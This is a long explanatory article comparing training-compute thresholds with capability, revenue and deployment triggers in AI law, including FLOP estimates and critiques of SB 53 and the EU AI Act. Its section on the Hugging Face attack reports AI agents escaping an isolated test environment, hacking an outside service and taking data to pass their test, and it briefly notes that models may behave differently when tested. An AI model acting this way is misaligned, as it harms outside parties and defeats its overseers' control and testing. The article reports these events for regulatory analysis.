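# Alternatives to training-compute thresholds in AI regulation: capability, risk, revenue and deployment triggers

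## What a regulatory trigger does and why laws began with training compute

Several governments now place extra duties on companies that build the most capable AI models, the large general systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These companies may have to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, guard the models against theft and report accidents. Most AI models could not help anyone make a weapon or break into a power grid, so lawmakers need a test, called a trigger, to pick out the few models or companies to which the duties apply. The threshold is the value at which a model or company meets that test, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations or $500 million in yearly revenue.

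The trigger in the earliest of these laws was the amount of computation used to train a model. Since 2024, legislators, researchers and AI companies have proposed other triggers: what a model can do in tests, how much harm it might cause, whether a public authority has designated it, how much its developer earns or spends, and how many people use it. Whether any of them works better depends partly on what the trigger is for.

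### Coverage and intervention

A coverage trigger determines who must follow the rules, and an intervention trigger determines when a government may stop or restrict a particular model. Road law has both for lorries. Driving a lorry above a certain weight requires a special licence, and an inspector who finds bad brakes can take the lorry off the road. Weight is quick to check, but an inspector can't judge the brakes from it.

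Two American measures apply to AI developers without giving officials the power to block a model's release. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 only encourages developers to give the federal government 30 days of access before a public release, and it explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements.

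Mistakes have more serious consequences with an intervention trigger than with a coverage trigger. A company wrongly included by a coverage trigger writes some unnecessary reports. An error in an intervention trigger keeps a harmless product off the market or lets a dangerous one onto it. A government can therefore accept a rough test for coverage but needs a much better one for intervention. Some of the disagreement over training compute comes from holding a coverage trigger to the standard of an intervention trigger.

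### How to count training compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer's computers adjust as they process text, images or other data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part.

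Training compute is the total number of operations used, not the speed at which they are performed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has covered, and a chip's operations per second to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip that many developers have used for training. At its peak it performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Training a model with 10^26 operations would therefore take more than half a million A100-weeks at peak speed, and more in practice because real training runs do not sustain that speed.

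Nobody counts the operations one by one. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of data, developers estimate

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut text). The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes 2 + 4 operations per parameter per token.

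Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model's training compute is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. It is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but does not count as a frontier model under California law.

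The formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is negligible for a model of this size. It also overstates the compute of "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, unless the developer counts only those parameters.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also accept a hardware-based estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one worked example, 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, at a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, come to about 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and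 exceeded the threshold. This should rarely matter much, because training compute grows about fourfold per year by Heim and Koessler's estimate, and at that pace a developer just below a threshold will usually cross it with its next model.

### What the first laws count

The first training-compute threshold to take effect came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined largely by capability: models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). It left the Secretary of Commerce to turn this definition into technical conditions. Until then, it used compute as a stopgap, applying the reporting duties to any model trained with more than 10^26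 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order also set a separate threshold for computing clusters, a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

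President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which was more compute than had been used to train any model then on the market. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to exceed it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a line ten times lower, and several models had probably crossed it by then. Behind it there is again a test of capability. A general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Above 10^25 FLOP the Act presumes that a model has them. Its developer can contest the presumption, for instance with benchmark results, but the burden of proof is on the developer, and the European Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards make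 the model harmless. (The Commission can also designate models that never reach the line, a power that a later section covers.)

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing resources long before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the run's compute before it starts.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, uses the same compute threshold without the cost condition. It covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to exceed that number. Developers in this group who also meet a revenue test have heavier duties.

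A threshold like 10^26 operations means little until the law specifies which computation counts toward it. Pre-training is the long main training run on general data. Developers then improve the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset, and through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is trained to favor those that score well. They may also use a model to generate training data, known as synthetic data, or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation.

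| Computation spent on | EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | counts | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | no rule | counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | counts | no rule | no rule |
| Failed experiments, safety tests | does not count | no rule | no rule |
| Training the larger model in a distillation | does not count | no rule | no rule |

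The European guidelines are the most detailed, though they do not bind courts. Under their general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in any case all compute that directly contributed to changing its parameters, including reinforcement learning. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The exclusion of the larger model in a distillation fits this rule badly, because the smaller model gets much of its ability from the larger one.

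The laws also differ in how they treat companies that modify someone else's model. In the EU, such a company takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than all but a few companies could use for a modification. SB 53 has no such rule. Its compute total includes "the original training run" and any later modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a small firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model must count all of the original training compute, but the statute is unclear.

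Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for counting only pre-training compute. Their reasons were that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model so many times, often at other companies, that recounting would be a burden for little gain. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Adding the 1% to the total therefore hardly makes it a better guide to what the model can do. They instead proposed setting the threshold lower from the start, with a safety margin of about a factor of ten. Reinforcement learning has since taken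 a much larger share of the compute, which weakens their case for leaving it out.

### A filter for finding models to examine

Heim and Koessler, whose paper is the fullest defence of compute thresholds, call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and propose using it only as an initial filter. The developer and the regulator would test models above the threshold, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A developer might have to take precautions, such as stronger security, as soon as its model crosses the threshold, but it should be able to drop them if the tests find nothing of concern.

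The argument is that a test that is easy to apply usually measures danger less directly, so the law should attach only light, reversible duties to it and keep heavier ones for cases with better evidence of danger. Other fields of regulation work the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

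Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain to base policy on and that any threshold would soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler grant much of the uncertainty but reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which is to act as a filter. This answers the objection that compute is a crude measure, since a filter can be crude, but it answers the objection about obsolescence less well, because a filter fails if it lets dangerous models through.

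They also compared training compute with ten other metrics, in a ranking they call a first pass. Compute rated "high" on ease of measurement, difficulty of circumvention, external verifiability and correlation with cost. It rated only "medium" on correlation with risk, below capability tests and direct estimates of risk. This largely explains why laws began with compute, because it was the easiest metric for a regulator to use and, in 2023 and 2024, it tracked risk closely enough. The same comparison yields six questions to ask about every other trigger.

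- Does it track danger? For compute the connection has three links. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability brings more ways to do harm. All three are loose, the last one especially, because harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well society can defend itself.

- How soon does it go stale? Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the line. Cheaper chips bring smaller firms above it, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless, which are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler wanted the US government to re-examine its line at least every couple of months.

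- Is it known before release? A developer can estimate compute before training begins, early enough to protect the model from theft while training is still under way. It cannot run a capability test on a model that does not exist yet.

- Can outsiders check it? A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and it can confirm this without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model. California's legislature wrote a similar concern into SB 53. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with a preference for ones that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that people other than the developer can verify.

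- Can a developer evade it? With a given algorithm, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the line gets a weaker model, so evasion defeats its own purpose. A developer that wants to stay under a line drawn on a test score can train the model to do badly on that test and lose little.

- Whom does it burden? Heim and Koessler put the chip costs of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, without staff and at an optimistic rental price. Few universities or start-ups could pay that. But the amount of compute that a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed line protects small developers a little less each year.

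## How training compute came apart from capability

Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds soon become obsolete, partly because small models had overtaken much larger ones. Her 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, used the example of Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. A year later, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, outperformed it on standard tests. By the 6 × P × D formula, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama, so the better model used roughly a fifth of the compute.

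Hooker recommended combining thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes with other measures of risk. Her objection was mostly a forecast at the time, since both models in her example were far below every general legal threshold and the strongest models still tended to have the largest training runs. Later evidence for her objection is stronger and includes leading models.

### Better algorithms

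Algorithmic efficiency improves when better model designs, data or training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times per year.

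At a threefold yearly gain, a result that once took 10^26 operations takes this much three years later:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. But the estimate is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, and that uncertainty compounds over three years.

| Compute needed halves every | Gain per year | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10^26 |
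| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The slowest and fastest cases differ by a factor of 25, so a legislature could not rely on a fixed efficiency correction written into the law.

The 2024 study measured how well models predict text. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, instead put scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, which is closer to what regulators care about. It found somewhat faster gains that were broadly consistent with earlier work.

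Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason not to apply one rate of efficiency gain to every developer. Earlier estimates implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with compute, so small developers may have gained much less than the average.

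How much this matters depends on what the threshold is meant to find. Leading developers use the better algorithms too, so efficiency alone would not stop the largest training runs from producing the best models. A compute threshold could therefore still work for watching only the most advanced models. But a fixed threshold gets worse each year at finding every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the compute needed to reach that ability falls while the ability stays just as dangerous.

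### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning after pre-training can make a model much more capable with little additional compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures on this. Its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, along with some ordinary fine-tuning, to turn V3's base model into R1, which it released in January 2025. On a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, V3 scored 39% and R1 scored 80%, about the same as OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time.

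DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3 and 147,000 for the additional work on R1, or about 5% more. Chip-hours are only a rough guide to operations, because chips run less efficiently when a model is generating text. Both models used about a thirtieth of the compute in California's threshold. The mathematics competition results show that ability can change a lot while training compute, the quantity used in the statute, barely changes. These results don't measure danger, however.

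Counting reinforcement learning toward the total, as California and the EU do, doesn't solve this, because the total counts every operation equally. An operation used for reinforcement learning can improve a model's ability in mathematics or programming much more than one used for pre-training.

Models like R1 also work through a problem at length before answering, which uses inference compute, the computation a finished model needs each time it runs. When OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in the same mathematics competition with one attempt at each. With the same training compute, the model solved 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts at each problem.

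That autumn, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that SB 1047 would probably have missed both o1-preview and o1-mini. The bill, which Governor Newsom had just vetoed, was explicitly meant for the next generation of frontier models. A training threshold also can't reflect what a user spends after training. An attacker who can pay for a thousand attempts has a stronger tool than one who can pay for only one, even with the same model.

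### Distillation

DeepSeek also distilled R1 by fine-tuning much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55% on the mathematics competition, well above V3, although its own training had probably taken less than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek tried both methods separately on a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47% after direct reinforcement learning and 73% after distillation.

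The small model's compute total shows almost nothing about where its ability came from. This is a minor problem when one company trains both models, because the large model may already bring that company under the law. It is more serious when another company collects the large model's outputs, through a paid service or from a published model, because that company may never train a large model itself.

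### Training over many sites

Spreading a training run over several data centres does not change the total compute, but it does change how easily an outsider can see that total. A run of 10^26 operations is above California's threshold whether it takes place in one building or ten.

Ball's example was a proposed rule that would require data centres to identify customers who rent enough compute for a large training run. A customer could try to avoid the rule by dividing the run among three or four facilities, so that none of them supplies enough compute to have to report it. Ball acknowledged that the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters and that distance slows this exchange. He also did not know whether a run could be divided among data centres with different owners.

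Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the same period, answers that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it, because it would stand a good chance of getting caught. That seems right for large American developers. Google trained a Gemini model across several data centres in 2023 and said so openly. Training over the public internet was much smaller in scale. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect finished training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. This took about 6 × 10^22 operations, some 1,700 times less than 10^26. Dispersed training therefore mainly makes compute reports harder to check, which a later section covers. It is a weaker reason to think that compute no longer tracks capability.

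### Leading models with smaller training runs

Until 2025, defenders of compute thresholds could argue that this applied only to developers behind the frontier, who were matching the previous year's abilities with less compute, while the newest abilities still appeared first in the largest training runs. *Transformer* made this argument in 2024, when it was a fair description of the field.

GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that more capable models need more training compute. In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model it had released earlier that year. Epoch had to rely on an estimate because OpenAI had not published totals for either model. It thought OpenAI had found better returns in improving a smaller model after pre-training than in another very large pre-training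 run. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once it had used up the gains that reinforcement learning could deliver with little compute.

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If he is right, most of those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though Anthropic is one of the companies the definition was written for.

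However, the statement is hard to use as evidence. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and Anthropic sells models of several sizes, so "most" could mean the smaller ones. He also didn't explain how he counted compute, and a model could be below 10^26 on pre-training alone but above it under SB 53's fuller count. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim, which helps Anthropic argue for a lower threshold in a dispute over a federal line of 10^25.

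A company can own an enormous amount of compute and still release models below a training-compute threshold. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. Heim and Koessler put the price of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. Even if the true price were several times higher, Anthropic could pay for such a run with a few days' spending. But much of the money goes to serving customers and to experiments, neither of which has to count toward any one model's training total.

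Training a new model with less than 10^26 operations would not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because a single earlier run above that threshold keeps a developer under the law. But some duties depend on each model. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a large developer must publish a report on capabilities and safety assessments before it deploys a new frontier model. The developer has no such duty for a model below the threshold, however capable that model is.

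### SB 53 and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype it did not plan to release. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised in Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the agents found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the environment and used it to reach the internet. They then combined further flaws with login credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took information that could help them pass the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the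 attack.

California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the attack had not met SB 53's reporting threshold. The state was referring to the law's definition of a reportable incident, not to the 10^26 training-compute threshold.

Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) sets out that definition, under which a developer must report four kinds of event:

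- Somebody gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law reserves the term for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

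As far as is known, the attack injured nobody, and there were no reports of damage close to a billion dollars. The remaining ground for a report is deception, which might have applied because the agents got out of a closed environment. But a regulator would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. The statute also exempts deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is such an evaluation.

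The compute threshold might also have kept the attack from counting as an incident, because the definition applies only to frontier models and OpenAI has not published training compute totals for the models involved. That question did not have to be settled, because the attack would have failed the definition even if the threshold had been 10^25 or zero.

A comparison with SB 1047 supports this reading. The vetoed bill had the same compute threshold but a broader definition of an incident. Developers would have had to report a model that acted without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho's newspaper that the state should have kept the earlier one.

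The proposals made since then mostly concern incidents and oversight. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get around other organisations' security. In November the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, whose recommendations would need legislation to take effect. It calls for broader incident reporting and, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. Its summary also includes mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, but no change to the 10^26 threshold.

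So the attack is good evidence that SB 53 asks for too few reports. It is poor evidence against compute thresholds.

### Ordinary models above the line

As compute gets cheaper and budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold can also start to cover companies whose models are far from the frontier. The law firm Orrick's guide *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) raises this possibility for SB 53, which was intended for a handful of well-funded developers.

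Two 2025 papers forecast how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gave 90% ranges for the end of 2028 of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 and 103 to 306 above 10^25. It also estimated that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with little growth.

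Both forecasts extrapolate from past growth in training compute, but the evidence from GPT-5 and Claude suggests that leading developers may not always keep increasing it at that rate. Models could then cross the thresholds later than projected, but the thresholds would also be a poorer guide to which models are the most capable. A developer that trains inefficiently could have to file reports for a mediocre model while a more skilled competitor's better model stays exempt.

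Ball pointed out in 2024 that cheaper compute calls for a higher threshold and better algorithms call for a lower one. He added that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters were matching the original version on important benchmarks. Even if an agency can change the threshold, no single number can solve both problems, because raising or lowering it to fix one makes the other worse.

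### Repairing the threshold

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, which would cover many of the efficient models that now fall below it. But if efficiency triples each year, the gains would offset this tenfold cut in just over two years. Another drawback is that, based on Kumar and Manning's ranges, the lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models as the higher one by the end of 2028.

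A second fix is to count more of the compute. *Transformer* suggested counting reinforcement learning, which SB 53 now includes, and perhaps inference. Inference compute is much harder to count because it depends on how long customers let a model reason and how popular the model is, which a developer can't know before release. A law could instead count the compute a model uses on a standard set of problems, but that is close to a capability test.

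Distillation leaves a more obvious gap. A legislature could close it by counting the larger model's compute, which the EU's guidelines leave out. But every small model distilled from a frontier model would then exceed the threshold, and a company that had only bought the outputs might be unable to find out how much compute the larger model used. A narrower rule could count that compute only when the same company or an affiliate had trained both models, but this would leave the gap open for companies that distill someone else's model.

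California's November report proposes a different use of compute figures. According to CalMatters, one of its recommendations is that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This figure would describe how a company uses its chips, and it would be useful even if no single model crossed a threshold.

Some versions of SB 1047 had a more direct fix, a clause that also covered models with capabilities similar to models above the threshold. *Transformer* calls this "a bit of a fudge" but accepts it. The clause would cover a distilled or very efficient model, but someone would have to test the model first to know that it applied.

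The main argument for repairing compute thresholds instead of dropping them is the cost of testing. If a law covers only dangerous models and has no cheap first filter, someone has to test every new model to see whether it is dangerous. *Transformer* argues that this would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and that start-ups would suffer most because, unlike OpenAI and Google, they can't afford a testing department. Counting users or measuring a model's impact would avoid the tests, but those figures exist only after release.

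This is a strong argument against universal testing. California may soon have to address it, since Governor Newsom's announcement refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", whereas UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the same recommendations as applying to major developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks. The argument is weaker against other simple filters. A company's revenue or research budget is also known before its next model comes out, so a law could use either one to exempt start-ups without measuring training compute.

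Adjusting the compute threshold for better algorithms means lowering it, and the lower it goes, the more small companies have to run the tests it was supposed to spare them. *Transformer* had said the burden would be light because the threshold would rise slowly over time, leaving only a handful of the largest developers above it.

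## Triggers based on tested capabilities

A capability trigger applies a rule to a model based on what the model can do in tests, however the developer trained it. A distilled or very efficient model is therefore treated the same as an equally capable one that took ten times the compute. According to Transformer, Governor Newsom raised this option in 2024 when he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on an evaluation of a system's actual risks.

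Other fields of law already base rules on test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) gives the example of the American limit on lead in children's products, which laboratories test against a maximum of 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. The amount of lead in a toy doesn't depend on the test, but an AI model's score depends heavily on how the testers set up the test and how much effort they put into it.

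### From a dangerous ability to a pass mark

The first step is to name the ability and the harm it could lead to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for dangerous abilities, sets five conditions for tracking an ability. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to the harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be a harm that people could not already cause with older tools, such as those available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

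Three areas met these conditions. Each has a "High" threshold, above which OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, above which it also requires them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without human help |
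| Cybersecurity | automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | fully automates AI research, for instance by achieving a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

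Requiring an ability to be measurable could exclude abilities that turn out to be dangerous. OpenAI puts abilities that it can't yet measure rigorously on a separate list for research, and these have no High or Critical threshold.

Someone then has to turn the description into a test. Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they use substitutes. In cybersecurity, these include capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text, and sessions in which experts direct a model to attack real software on isolated machines. These tests are fairly close to real attacks, because an attack on a program either works or fails. Biological capabilities are harder to test, because testers can ask a model for advice on making a weapon but can't have anyone make it.

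A threshold's wording also affects what the test will miss. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cybersecurity threshold vague and notes that it requires "automating" an attack. A model could make human hackers far more effective long before it automated their work and might still fall below the threshold.

A law then needs a pass mark, and a short test gives only a rough result. Suppose a test consists of 20 independent tasks and a model solves 10. The standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance with a different set of similar tasks, is

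√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

The 95% range for the model's true success rate is roughly 28% to 72%. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points either way would take about 380 tasks. Hard, realistic tasks are expensive to write, and many of the best tests have far fewer than 380.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) recommends a margin of safety to allow for tests that understate a model's ability. If experts think a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of the tasks, and the test might understate its ability by 20 points, the trigger should be set at 40%. The margin will catch some harmless models, which is acceptable for a coverage trigger but much harder to justify for an intervention trigger.

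Testers also have to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They can improve the prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer, train it further on the type of task or switch off its safeguards. An attacker could do some of this too. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

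After the tests, somebody has to decide how to respond to the results. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight.

The developer must then repeat the tests as the model changes. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A law would have to specify which changes require a new test. Requiring one for every small update would keep developers testing constantly, but if only new models had to be tested, the law could still accept an old result after months of reinforcement learning had made the model much more capable. OpenAI runs quick automated tests often and checks them against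 occasional, more thorough ones.

### One domain or a general index

OpenAI's thresholds each concern a single domain. A legislature could instead use a general index, which is one number for a model's overall ability. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, like the *Rosetta Stone* paper, puts many benchmarks on a single scale. The usual method gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability:

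expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one point above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model two points above it should score 88%. Given enough overlapping results, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

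An index like this takes little extra testing, because developers already run many of the benchmarks. It also doesn't require anyone to foresee which ability will turn out to be dangerous. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, object that tests of dangerous abilities can't find a danger nobody has thought of. They want governments to be able to pause very large training runs, and they prefer compute as the trigger. They would use broad capability tests only to adjust the compute threshold. When a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed, an expert panel would lower the threshold. Only the leading models would need testing.

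The weakness of a general index is that it doesn't identify the danger. A model built for biology could be dangerous and still have a low overall score because it is poor at mathematics and programming. A model with a high score might be no help to someone making a weapon. So a general index could reasonably decide which developers must publish safety reports, but a regulator that wants to restrict a model's hacking features needs evidence about hacking. (An index also needs harder benchmarks as models reach the top of the old ones, a problem for a later section.)

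OpenAI has made the most prominent proposal for a general measure. Late in 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for common industry standards requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, which OpenAI considers its closest approximation of a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations.

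Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = e^(−(sum of ln p) ÷ N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

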